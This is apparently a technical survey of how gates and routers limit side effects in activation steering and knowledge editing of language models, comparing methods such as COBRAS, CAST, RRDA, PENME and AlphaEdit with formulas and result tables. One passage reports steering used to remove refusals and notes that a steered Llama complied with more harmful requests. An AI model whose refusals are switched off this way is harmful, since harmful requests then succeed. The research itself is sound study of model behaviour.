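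Dalili and colleagues traced the cliff on Llama to a mismatch in the calibration. The stored activations come from questions followed by answers, but the gate runs on prompts that have no answer yet. As a result, the distance of even a typical TruthfulQA prompt falls at the 96th percentile of the stored distances, while that of a typical GSM8K prompt falls at the 99.2nd. A good τ has to fall in the narrow range between the two, and a developer can't find the upper limit of that range without some out-of-scope prompts to test.

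The support gate avoids the mismatch by comparing prompts with prompts. As p rose from 0.6 to 0.9, GSM8K accuracy on Llama fell gradually from 49.7% to 43.6%. In the main comparison, at p = 0.8, the support gate scored 64.8% on TruthfulQA and 48.6% on GSM8K, slightly better than the nearest-neighbour gate.

### Adding a gate or choosing a gentler edit

A developer can also reduce side effects without a gate, by rejecting edits that disturb ordinary text too much. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *SteeringSafety*. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce social bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets, most of them unrelated to the steered behaviour.

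Two measures summarise the results. If y is the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ the steered one, both between 0 and 1, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets]

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5. Entanglement measures side effects. Because it squares the changes, it treats improvements and losses alike and gives more weight to changes concentrated in a few datasets. If ten datasets each move by 2 points, entanglement is 2, but if one moves by 20 points and the other nine don't change, it is 6.3.

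The experiment had three settings. The *standard* setting uses a filter that discards any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions by more than a fixed amount. The *unfiltered* setting removes the filter and uses the combination that works best on the target behaviour. The *conditional* setting also removes the filter but adds a CAST gate, which applies steering only when a prompt resembles those for the target behaviour.

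Neither standard nor unfiltered steering has a gate, so comparing them tests a change in the edit. Removing the filter made steering more effective against refusals and hallucination, but often more than doubled the side effects. Comparing unfiltered with conditional steering comes closer to testing the gate. On refusals, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were nearly as small as those of standard steering. On hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only minor side effects.

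That last result is odd, because a gate can only withhold an edit. Either the gate withheld the edit on target prompts where it would have done harm, or the search produced different edits once the gate was in place. In the second case, the comparison changed both components at once.

Conditional steering did worse on bias. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the gate firing too often, because the bias prompts resemble the everyday instructions they used to calibrate it. That would explain extra side effects but not a weaker effect on bias, since a gate that fired on every prompt would only reproduce the unfiltered edit. For the gate itself to weaken the edit, it would also have to miss some of the bias prompts. Both errors are plausible if the gate separates the two kinds of prompt poorly.

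Some large side effects remained with the gate in place. After conditional steering against one kind of hallucination, Llama complied with more harmful requests, agreed with more toxic statements and did worse on moral questions. CAST leaves the model unchanged when its gate is shut, so these changes must come mostly from the gate opening when it should have stayed shut.

A better gate might have had a larger effect. For simplicity, the team took the condition vector from the same pool of candidate directions as the steering vectors, but the direction that best detects a behaviour often isn't the one that best changes it. The published comparison also averages over five methods, so it could hide larger benefits or harms from the gate for individual methods.

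### Several routers on the same facts

In knowledge editing, a swap of routers shows how much the right gate depends on the kind of near negative. Zhang and Huang store each edit as a line of text. A router compares the query with these records and picks one or none, and the line it picks goes into the prompt. They tried several routers on the same records:

- One fires if the query contains the name of the edited subject.
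- Another also requires some of the words that express the relation.
- The third is a small neural network that looks at which words the query and the record contain, trained partly on near negatives.
- The fourth uses BGE, a sentence encoder, and compares the meanings of whole sentences.

The table gives the share of locality prompts on which the router correctly picked no record. A dash marks an unreported combination.

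| Router | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject name | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Subject name and relation words | – | 0.910 |
| Small neural network | 0.985 | – |
| BGE sentence encoder | 0.490 | 0.900 |

No router is best on both datasets. CounterFact's locality prompts keep the relation and change the subject, so the sentences mean nearly the same thing and BGE fires on half of them. A router that matches the subject's name rejects almost all of them. But the version of zsRE used here keeps the subject and changes the relation, so the name-matching router fires on every locality prompt. On a harder set of CounterFact prompts that mention the edited subject in irrelevant contexts, the name-matching router decides correctly on 79%, compared with about 99% for the neural network.

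Zhang and Huang used the neural network for CounterFact and BGE for zsRE. The network intervened less readily on CounterFact, which probably made it miss more rewordings. If the router test contained equal numbers of edited prompts, rewordings and locality prompts, the overall accuracies imply that the network recognised about 62% of rewordings and BGE about 78%. The finished editor gave the new answer for 63% of CounterFact rewordings, so missed rewordings could explain most of its failures on them.

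This comparison scores the routers' decisions and not the model's answers, and the model may still ignore an irrelevant record in its prompt.

### A second adapter for when no edit applies

Zhang and Huang then kept the router and changed what came after it. Their editor, RRDA, has two LoRA adapters. The *edit adapter* makes the model favour the new answer when there is a record in the prompt. The *locality adapter* acts when the router has found nothing, and makes the model favour the old answer. Its training loss is

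log(1 + exp[m − score(old) + score(new)])

where the score of an answer is the average log-probability of its tokens. The loss is close to zero once the old answer leads the new one by clearly more than the margin m.

For each prompt, RRDA follows one of three rules:

- If the prompt is *direct*, meaning that it has the wording of the edit itself, RRDA inserts the record and applies the edit adapter at a strength of 0.75.
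- If the prompt isn't direct but the router finds a record, RRDA inserts it and applies the edit adapter at a strength of 0.5.
- If the prompt isn't direct and the router finds nothing, RRDA inserts no text and applies the locality adapter at a strength of 0.75.

The comparison below uses 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with BGE as the router throughout. A rewording counts as correct if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and a locality prompt counts as correct if the old or protected answer is more probable.

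| What follows the router | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.249 | 0.820 |
| Record only | 0.823 | 0.760 |
| Record and one adapter | 0.840 | 0.763 |
| Record and one adapter trained to limit side effects | 0.836 | 0.763 |
| Both adapters but no record | 0.255 | 0.941 |
| Record and both adapters (RRDA) | 0.836 | 0.880 |

The record accounts for nearly all of the change in the answer. RRDA's advantage is in locality, where it scores 0.88, compared with 0.7625 for either editor with a single adapter. The gap is wider on Qwen3-8B, at 0.87 compared with 0.695. Since the router is the same in every comparison, the gain must come from the adapters.

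The locality adapter helps on prompts that the router had correctly rejected, by making the model favour the old answer more often than it did before any editing. It does not seem to repair the router's misfires, since inserting records lowers locality by about 6 points both without adapters (from 0.820 to 0.760) and with them (from 0.941 to 0.880).

RRDA's locality is therefore higher than the base model's, which is possible only because the test compares two fixed answers. Under the definition that requires unchanged behaviour, some of this gain would count as a change. The design also loses a main advantage of a gate, because the unmodified base model no longer handles queries unrelated to any edit. For example, the model would answer a question about why the sky is blue with the locality adapter switched on. The adapter was trained only to choose between old and new facts, and the experiment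 doesn't test how it affects other text.

Another caveat applies to the first of the three rules. RRDA is told which prompts are direct during the test, which is a partial oracle, so the reliability scores don't test the router. The effect is probably small, because the chosen routers recognised every direct prompt in their own tests and a deployed system could find exact wordings by matching text. The label therefore mainly sets the adapter's strength. The single-adapter editors are also the researchers' own simplified versions of published methods, and the originals might do better.

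### A gate against random skipping

Any gate that switches steering off some of the time will undo some of the harm steering causes, because the model is steered less. Comparing a gated model with a constantly steered one can therefore make a useless gate look good. The fairest control is a gate that switches steering off just as often but at random times, and *VERS* is the only one of the four papers to include it.

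Constant steering against doubt cut token use by 29.5% on 400 hard maths questions, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Some of the doubts it removed would presumably have been useful, so the gate was meant to suspend steering when a useful doubt was about to start.

To find useful doubts, the researcher stopped the model before and after each episode of doubt and forced it to answer. An episode counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as redundant if a right answer stayed the same. Of 43,539 episodes, 1.8% were useful and 41% were redundant. In most of the others, the answer was wrong both before and after. A probe on the activation at each paragraph break predicted whether a useful episode came next with an AUROC of 0.84.

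Like the gate, the control suspended steering for four breaks at a time, but it started each suspension at random instead of when the probe's score was high. The gate left 27.8% of breaks unsteered and the control 28.2%. The edit, its strength and the amount of steering were therefore almost the same, and the two conditions differed only in which breaks were steered.

On another 400 hard questions, the gate was 1 point less accurate than the control, a difference that could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher). Its token savings were clearly lower, by 9.3 points.

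| Steering | Useful episodes | Redundant episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| At every break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate keeps four times as many useful episodes as constant steering, and random skipping keeps twice as many. But the gate also lets through far more redundant episodes than random skipping does. For every 100 redundant episodes let through, the gate kept about six useful ones and random skipping kept about eight.

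This was hard to predict from the probe's AUROC because useful doubts are so rare. On unsteered text, with the threshold set so that the gate fired at 10% of breaks, it fired at 37% of the breaks that came just before a useful episode. Only about 0.5% of all breaks come just before one, so fewer than 2% of the gate's firings were correct. That is nearly four times the chance rate, but it wasn't enough to improve the answers. The probe was also trained on unsteered text, and with steering on, the gate fired at 12% of breaks instead of 10%.

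The nearest-neighbour gate had no random control, but one is hardly necessary on Llama. To restore GSM8K, a random gate would have had to switch off nearly all steering, which would also have removed the gain on TruthfulQA. CAST passes the same informal test on refusals, where it kept the intended effect and removed most of the side effects, but it does not pass on bias.

### What moved with the gate and what moved with the edit

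COBRAS gives the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of change because Dalili and colleagues changed one component at a time on Llama. The support gate stays at p = 0.7 in the table below except where noted.

| Version of COBRAS | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.6 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| Equal weight for all stored activations | 62.9 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
| Full strength even on activations that already point the right way | 34.3 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
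| The same, with shorter steps to compensate | 50.4 | 49.4 | 61.6 |
| Straight-line distances instead of angles | 61.5 | 15.1 | 61.6 |
| No gate | 67.6 | 0.6 | 44.4 |

The second, third and fourth rows change the edit and leave the gate alone. They move TruthfulQA by as much as 29 points and GSM8K by less than one. Removing the gate does roughly the opposite, adding 4 points on TruthfulQA and taking 49 off GSM8K. (One could call the adjustment in the third row a second soft gate, since it depends on the activation, but it controls how strongly to steer and ignores whether the prompt resembles the training data.)

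This division is partly built in, because swapping edits has no effect where the gate is closed. Where the gate stays partly open, as it does for Natural Questions on Llama, the division should no longer hold, because any difference in how much harm the edits do would affect the score.

In the other experiments, the effects of the gate and the edit are harder to separate. In *SteeringSafety*, choosing gentler edits reduced the side effects without any gate but also weakened the steering. The gate could reduce them on refusals without that loss. For RRDA, changing the edit but keeping the same router raised locality by 12 points, which would be impossible if rejected prompts went to the unmodified base model. Neither swap helped with the doubt-reducing direction. Besides replacing the gate, the researcher built a new direction from redundant doubts only, hoping to spare the useful ones. The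 new direction was nearly parallel to one built from useful doubts, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, and its results were within a point of the original's.

In the row with straight-line distances, both the edit and the gate changed, though the swap is easy to misread as a change to the edit alone. COBRAS uses these distances to compute its steps, but the gate uses them too, so it changed even though the team recalibrated it to the same coverage. The TruthfulQA score fell by only 2 points while the GSM8K score collapsed, as one would expect if the gate had started to misfire on maths problems. Dalili and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

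## Why do gates misfire, and what reduces it?

Most gates for stored facts can fail in much the same way as the straight-line version of COBRAS. They compare a query with something in the store, and the result often depends on a similarity unrelated to whether the edit applies.

### Similarity follows the wording

Suppose an editor stores a new answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The gate should open for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and stay shut for "The twin city of Portsmouth is", although the Portsmouth prompt looks more like the edit. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such a lookalike is closer to the edit than a true rewording. In the network's second layer, it was closer for 46% of test edits in T5-small, 10% in GPT2-XL and 11% in Llama-2-7B. In those cases, any radius large enough to include the rewording also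 includes the lookalike.

The problem was worse in the middle layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found the same in newer models in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They also found that the last token's activation usually did worse on CounterFact than the average activation over all tokens. RILKE takes its keys from the last token at a middle layer, so it compares activations where shared wording matters most.

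Models trained to compare sentences do better, but only on some kinds of differences. In the 2026 tests, two such models almost always separated prompts about different people. They struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" and the same sentence with "outside". Rizwan, Haider and colleagues suggest that training rewards whichever difference is easiest to detect, which is often a name. For a knowledge editor, the question about the deputy prime minister is the hard case.

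These near-perfect results on names seem to conflict with those of the BGE router, which accepted half of CounterFact's near negatives. Both the encoders and the tests differ. The 2026 test measures only whether the rewording is closer to the edit than the lookalike is, while a gate needs one cut-off that works for every edit. If one edit's rewording scores 0.95 and its lookalike 0.90, and another edit's rewording scores 0.85 and its lookalike 0.70, both rankings are right. But a cut-off low enough to accept the second edit's rewording also accepts the first edit's lookalike.

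### Keys that don't identify a fact

Weight editors have the same problem without an explicit gate. When ROME stores a fact under a key k\*, the strength of the edit on a later activation k depends on

β(k) = kᵀ C⁻¹ k\*

where C records how activations vary and overlap in ordinary text. The input receives a share β(k) / β(k\*) of the full edit. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, call β the whitened similarity and measured this share for 100 CounterFact examples in Llama-2. Rephrasing the subject (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens generally cut the share from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text left it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

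They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with a high β. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended with the name "Kobe". These passages' scores are on a different scale, so we can't tell from them what share of an edit about Jordan would reach Kobe Bryant. But enlarging the edit to reach more rephrasings of "Michael Jordan" would also change more of what the model says about Bryant.

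These keys also contain nothing about the relation, because ROME takes them at the subject's last token. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore produce the same key.

Yan and colleagues' remedy, REP, trains a small adapter that can move a key before it reaches the edited weights:

k̂ = k + g(k) · p(k)

The projection p(k) determines how to move the key, and the gate g(k) determines for each token whether to move it. Training pulls the keys of many rephrasings towards k\* and penalises any movement of k\*. In use, the gate opens only above a threshold, which the researchers set to 0.9.

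With ROME on Llama-2-7B, REP raised success on rephrased subjects from 61.0% to 88.0% for phrasings used in training and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. Locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. On CounterFact, locality fell by 0.4 to 16.1 points in all twelve combinations of editor and model.

REP's design is likely to reduce misses but not misfires. When its gate is shut, the original key still reaches the edited weights, so the edit affects a passage about Kobe Bryant as much as it did before REP was added. When the gate is open, the adapter moves the key towards the edit, as it was trained to do. The training losses include no unrelated subjects, so the gate doesn't learn which keys to leave alone. Yan and colleagues tested REP with only one edit at a time.

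### Training on near negatives

Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues did train on near negatives. Their editor, PENME, passes activations through a small network and compares the results. For two prompts at distance d, the training loss is

½d² if the pair should match, and ½ max(0, m − d)² if it should not

The first part pulls rewordings towards the edit, and the second pushes lookalikes and unrelated edits at least a margin m away. After training, the share of test edits that were closer to a lookalike than to their rewording fell from 46% to 6.4% in T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% in GPT2-XL and from 11% to 0% in Llama-2-7B.

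PENME also gives each edit its own threshold, equal to the distance from the edit to its farthest training rewording plus a small allowance. The allowance is necessary because new rewordings tended to lie farther from the edit than the training ones. New lookalikes tended to lie closer than those in training, so a threshold that excludes lookalikes in training is less likely to exclude them in use.

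The table compares PENME with GRACE on Llama-2-7B after 2,000 CounterFact edits. For the last row, the researchers trained PENME's network on 2,000 other edits and then froze it.

| Editor | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| PENME | 0.906 | 0.869 |
| PENME, network trained on other edits | 0.818 | 0.871 |

The frozen network did less well on zsRE, with a locality of 0.716, even though zsRE's out-of-scope questions were unrelated to the edits. Training the network on the zsRE edits themselves gave 0.987. The frozen network had trained only on CounterFact's prompts, which are mostly unfinished statements, and may not have learned to separate questions. These results also don't show whether PENME would reject a question about the deputy prime minister, because CounterFact's lookalikes name a different subject from the edit.

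*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case, using models that handle images. Its near negatives are questions about something else in the same picture. In one model, BLIP2-OPT, the average similarity between the raw last-token activations and the edit was 0.75 for in-scope questions and 0.68 for near negatives. After training on both kinds of question, the averages were 0.70 and 0.30, on either side of the gate's cut-off of 0.5.

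A gating method with good average results on one model can still misfire often on another. After editing, BLIP2-OPT preserved 86% of its answers to near negatives, but InternVL3.5 preserved only 24%. Answers can change only when this gate opens, so it must have misfired on at least 14% of near negatives in BLIP2-OPT and 76% in InternVL3.5.

### Confidence that no longer discriminates

Raising the threshold reduces misfires only if wrong matches score lower than right ones. INLAY has a second network, a verifier, that reads the query together with a retrieved edit and scores the match. On MQuAKE, Singh raised the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97, but no decisions changed because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. Recalibrating the verifier's threshold reduced the rate of false firing only from 18.33% to 18.22%.

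Singh calls such a verifier saturated. If it gives 0.99 to the best match and 0.98 to four unrelated edits, the 0.99 contains almost no information about the best match. A small *margin*, the best score minus the runner-up's, can reveal this. Anything about a query that raises its score against every edit, such as a common sentence pattern, largely cancels out in the subtraction. The scores below are invented.

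| Query | Best match | Runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording of one stored question | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Question that resembles many edits | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Near negative of one edit | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

A threshold on the best score treats all three queries alike. Requiring the best score to lead the next by a margin of 0.1 would reject the second query but still accept the third, because a near negative can resemble only one stored edit. The margin can also cause misses when two stored edits both fit a question, such as edits naming an old and a new prime minister, because neither will lead by much.

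Singh then trained a small model to predict from the whole set of candidates whether INLAY had retrieved the right edit. Its inputs included the margins, the number of candidates above the threshold and the variety of subjects among them. Trained on CounterFact and WikiUpdate, it reached an AUROC of 0.956 on the held-out MQuAKE dataset. Margin features accounted for 71.5% of the total weight. The largest single weight, −1.43, was on the score of the best competing candidate, so a strong runner-up lowered the predicted chance of a correct retrieval more than any other input did.

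Using this predictor in the gate raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the three MQuAKE conditions, or ten more correct answers out of 63 in each. This is the trained router that did no better than Singh's one-line rule, and Singh later concluded that it had helped mainly by switching off harmful gates. The AUROC still shows that the candidates' scores contain information about whether the retrieved edit is the right one. But every query in the test had an edit that applied to it, so the AUROC doesn't show whether the predictor can recognise a query that has none.

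### More edits, more chances of a false match

Suppose an out-of-scope query has a probability p of falsely matching any one stored edit, and that the matches are independent. It avoids a single edit with probability 1 − p and all N edits with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one misfire is about 10% for 1,000 edits and 63% for 10,000. To keep it at 1% with 10,000 edits, p would have to be about one in a million. A threshold that works well in a small test can therefore be far too loose for a large store of edits.

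Singh found a large effect of this kind in a test of 400 successive edits to GPT-2-XL. INLAY's locality was 0.567 with no margin. If every misfire changed the answer, the formula gives p ≈ 0.0014, or 14 times the rate in the example. Requiring a margin of 0.15 raised locality to 1.0, which is consistent with most false matches coming from queries that resembled several edits about equally.

The margin seems to have reduced reliability on the edited prompts very little. The combined score rose from 0.7221 to 0.9975, and both values are consistent with a harmonic mean of locality and reliability, with reliability at about 0.995. If Singh computed the score this way, it leaves out rewordings of the edited prompts, which a stricter gate is more likely to miss.

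Real matches aren't independent, however. A query that resembles one edit about British politics probably resembles several, and this clustering makes a false match less likely than the formula predicts for the same average p. PENME's locality on Llama-2-7B implies a misfire rate of about 13% at 2,000 edits, again assuming that every misfire changes the answer. The formula would then predict about 30% at 5,000, but Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues report hardly any decline beyond 2,000. Most of PENME's misfires probably come from the one edit that a prompt was written to resemble, which is in the store at every size. (The researchers also retrained the network for each size.)

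A larger store also makes it harder to find the right edit. RILKE's top match was right only 51% of the time with 15,000 edits in the store. Putting all the edits into the prompt doesn't avoid the problem. *InComeS* (2025) notes that models tend to get worse at finding the relevant edit as the list grows.

### When the model writes its own answer

A gate that reads activations during the answer can pass tests under teacher forcing and still fail in free generation. Teacher forcing supplies the same answer text the edit was trained on, whereas in free generation the gate acts on whatever the model has written so far. If the gate closes after "Andy", the original weights produce the next word, which may not be "Burnham". A wrong word then makes the text even less like the text used in training.

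This may be why WISE gave the right answer on only 98 of 147 edits to GPT-J-6B (66.67%), although the editing software had recorded 141 as successful. Singh attributes the discrepancy to the routing step.

Singh's other results suggest that routing explains only part of WISE's loss. In a run of 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same model, reliability was 1.00 for WISE and 0.99 for ROME. In the test of 147 edits, ROME scored about 84%. ROME has no gate, so its drop of about 15 points must have another cause. If that cause affected WISE equally, about 18 of the 33 points that WISE lost could be due to routing.

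Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the usual test with a more realistic one, in which the model is first given an instruction and then generates text freely until it stops on its own. The table gives reliability on CounterFact after single edits.

| Model | ROME, usual test | ROME, realistic test | WISE, usual test | WISE, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.999 | 0.521 |
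| Mistral-7B | 0.965 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.999 | 0.877 | 0.807 | 0.212 |

WISE lost much more than ROME on every model. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong text that the model adds after the correct answer. Either the side memory never learned to stop, which is a fault in the edit, or the gate should have switched back to the original weights once the answer was complete. Neither fault explains Singh's result, because Singh's scoring ignores any text after a correct answer.

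When Wang and colleagues introduced WISE, they showed that its routing score separated edited prompts and their rewordings from unrelated queries. They measured the score on the queries but not while the model was generating answers. Recording it at every generation step for Singh's failed edits would show whether the score fell below the threshold, which would mean the gate failed, or stayed above it, which would mean the side memory produced the wrong answer.

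### A better gate with almost the same score

INLAY also has a *relation check*, which tests whether a query concerns the stored relation rather than just the same subject. In a teacher-forced test, turning it on cut over-firing from 0.9667 to 0.6667. Both figures are multiples of 1/30, so the test may have used as few as 30 prompts.

Singh later found that a bug had disabled the check whenever INLAY generated text, including in the published RippleEdits results. Fixing the bug raised the score only from 0.2253 to 0.2283 on GPT-J-6B and from 0.2871 to 0.2891 on Qwen2.5-7B. Singh considers both changes within noise.

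Part of the explanation is that a better gate can raise the score only slightly. The score combines *propagation*, which measures whether the consequences of an edit come out right, with *preservation*, which measures whether other facts about the subject come out right. The published figures are consistent with an average that gives propagation twice the weight of preservation. The unedited GPT-J-6B scores only 0.17 on preservation because it answers few of these questions correctly, and INLAY scores 0.05. If the full cut in over-firing had carried over, and each avoided misfire had restored the base model's answer, the combined score would have risen by about 1.2 points on GPT-J-6B and 2.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. The actual gains were 0.3 and 0.2 points.

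The improvement may therefore not have carried over from teacher forcing to free generation, or from one set of prompts to another. The check may also have blocked some questions that the edit should affect. After the edit about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, the question about his mother is out of scope and the one about his country's currency is in scope. Both ask about a relation other than citizenship, so a check that rejects one is likely to reject the other. Each point of propagation lost this way would cancel two points of preservation gained in the weighted score. Singh doesn't report propagation and preservation separately for the repeated test, so we can't tell whether this happened.

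Even with a gate that restored all of the base model's preservation without hurting propagation, INLAY would score only about 0.27 on GPT-J-6B and 0.35 on Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieving the edit and putting it in the prompt scored 0.40 and 0.44 on the same models. Even if INLAY's gate correctly opens for the question about DiCaprio's currency, the model will output "Syria".

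## What can the edit itself contribute to selectivity?

INLAY's gate opened correctly, so the answer "Syria" is a failure of the edit. An edit also affects selectivity through how much damage it does each time the gate opens when it shouldn't. If an edit did no damage on any input, the editor would need no gate, and several methods try to bring the damage close to zero.

### A correct decision followed by a failed edit

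A model's activations roughly indicate whether its answer will be wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same signal can also correct the answer. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five larger models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76.

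The edit added a vector at one layer, just before the model wrote the first word of its answer. This vector was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, calculated after reducing the activations to their main directions of variation. The edit was tested at six strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other, and corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

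The test included only questions that the model had got wrong, so it in effect had an oracle gate. A perfect probe would not have helped, so the edit caused the whole failure.

Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment at the last layer and with other ways of sampling the answer, and again corrected nothing. They did not test stronger edits, such as steering several positions or layers at once, removing individual features or attention heads, or copying activations from one run into another, and they accept that one of these might work. A result of exactly zero is a little odd, because each model had at least about 180 wrong answers, and an edit that changed many of them should have fixed a few by luck. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed an answer at all, so the edit may have been too weak.

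A more basic reason to expect failure is that one fixed vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. It can help only if the model already has the fact but something keeps it from giving that answer. This may be why steering raises scores on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. If the model lacks the fact, the edit has to supply it or make the model say "I don't know".

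### Reciting a fact and reasoning from it

Even when an edit supplies a fact, the model may not be able to use it. Singh compared several editors on the same 100 edits from RippleEdits and had the model write out its answers. The table separates propagation (consequences of the edit) from preservation (other facts about the subject).

| Editor | Propagation, GPT-J-6B | Preservation, GPT-J-6B | Propagation, Qwen2.5-7B | Preservation, Qwen2.5-7B |
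|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026 | 0.170 | 0.043 | 0.372 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 0.457 | 0.276 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| WISE | 0.477 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.325 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.170 | 0.082 | 0.206 | 0.093 |
| ROME | 0.166 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 0.107 |
| INLAY | 0.313 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.170 |

Preservation here counts correct answers, so it does not measure locality alone. Even the unedited model scores only 0.17 and 0.37, so the other scores are best compared with its scores in the first row. AlphaEdit kept about half of the unedited model's score on GPT-J and a quarter on Qwen. Retrieved text scores higher than no edit, perhaps because the extra text helps the model answer in the expected form.

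Where the new fact enters the model helps explain the propagation scores. A sentence in the prompt passes through every layer, so the model can combine "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria" with a question about his country's currency and answer "the Syrian pound". INLAY adds the stored answer, "Syria", only after the last layer, too late for the model to use it to work out the currency. Its propagation scores of 0.31 and 0.35 probably come from questions whose right answer is the stored one, such as questions that call the subject by another name.

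ROME and AlphaEdit write to middle layers, so later layers could in principle use the new fact, but both editors scored lower than INLAY. ROME and AlphaEdit tune the new value until the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, which doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact to answer other questions.

On GPT-J, WISE had the best propagation but poor preservation, as if its gate opened for nearly every question about the subject. On Qwen, its scores were close to those of the unedited model, as if the gate hardly opened. The comparison with the other methods is not quite even, because WISE accumulated its edits while every other method started each edit from a clean model.

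Text in the prompt can also change answers to unrelated questions. In Singh's CounterFact tests, the retrieved-text method left only 46% of locality answers unchanged on GPT-J and 41% on Qwen. Because a model can reason flexibly from text in its prompt, an irrelevant sentence can influence its answer.

### A weight change that avoids preserved inputs

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to lower the damage instead. An edit replaces the last matrix W of a feed-forward network with W + Δ. W turns each key k (the list of numbers that enters it) into a value Wk, so the output for a key stays the same exactly when Δk = 0. Fang, Jiang and colleagues therefore look for changes that meet this condition for a large sample of keys.

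The sample consists of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which form the columns of a matrix K₀. The method has three steps:

- It computes K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀. A direction x is perpendicular to every sampled key exactly when K₀K₀ᵀx = 0, because xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx equals ‖K₀ᵀx‖², the sum of the squared overlaps between x and the keys.
- It finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero. No sampled key has any component along them. With these eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ keeps the part of a key that lies along them and deletes the rest, so PK₀ = 0.
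- It multiplies every proposed change by P. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀, whatever Δ is.

The directions that P keeps are called the null space. Within it, the editor is free to fit the new fact. For a first edit with key k₁ and target value v₁, it minimises

‖(W + ΔP)k₁ − v₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where the second term keeps the change small. Solving this shows that the edit shifts the output for any later key k by

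[k₁ᵀPk / (1 + k₁ᵀPk₁)] (v₁ − Wk₁)

The fraction has the same role as the overlap in ROME, but the directions that the sampled keys use do not contribute to it. For later edits, Fang and colleagues also penalize changes to the outputs for keys they have already edited.

A small example shows both the protection and its limit. Suppose keys have two entries, every sampled key lies along the first axis, and the edited key k₁ is (3, 4). P then keeps only the second entry, so k₁ᵀPk₁ = 4 × 4 = 16.

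| Key | Calculation | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled key (7, 0) | 0/17 | 0% |
| Edited key (3, 4) | 16/17 | 94% |
| Near negative outside the sample (3, 3) | 12/17 | 71% |

The projection protects the sampled key, but the near negative still gets most of the edit. The projection can also weaken the edit where it should work. If the edited key were (5, 1), it would get only half of the shift. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this as a tradeoff of the method, since the edit becomes less effective the more the edited key overlaps with the preserved ones.

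After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts and 94.2% of rewordings. The figures for MEMIT, which penalises changes to preserved outputs but doesn't forbid them, were 65.7% and 64.7%. Specificity was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, down from 89.5% in the unedited model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same results for AlphaEdit, with a specificity of 69.0%. CounterFact's near negatives therefore seem to behave like the last row of the example, since a proof about the sampled keys doesn't cover them.

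### Steering without moving attention away

A projection can also make a steering vector less harmful. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo and colleagues add their vector r to the attention queries at strength λ. This changes the gap between the scores of tokens a and b by

λ r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

where kₐ and k_b are the tokens' keys. Attention depends only on these gaps, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A vector perpendicular to every difference between keys would therefore do no damage, but it would have no effect at all. Luo and colleagues found that the conflict was severe in practice. Removing the directions that explain just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering.

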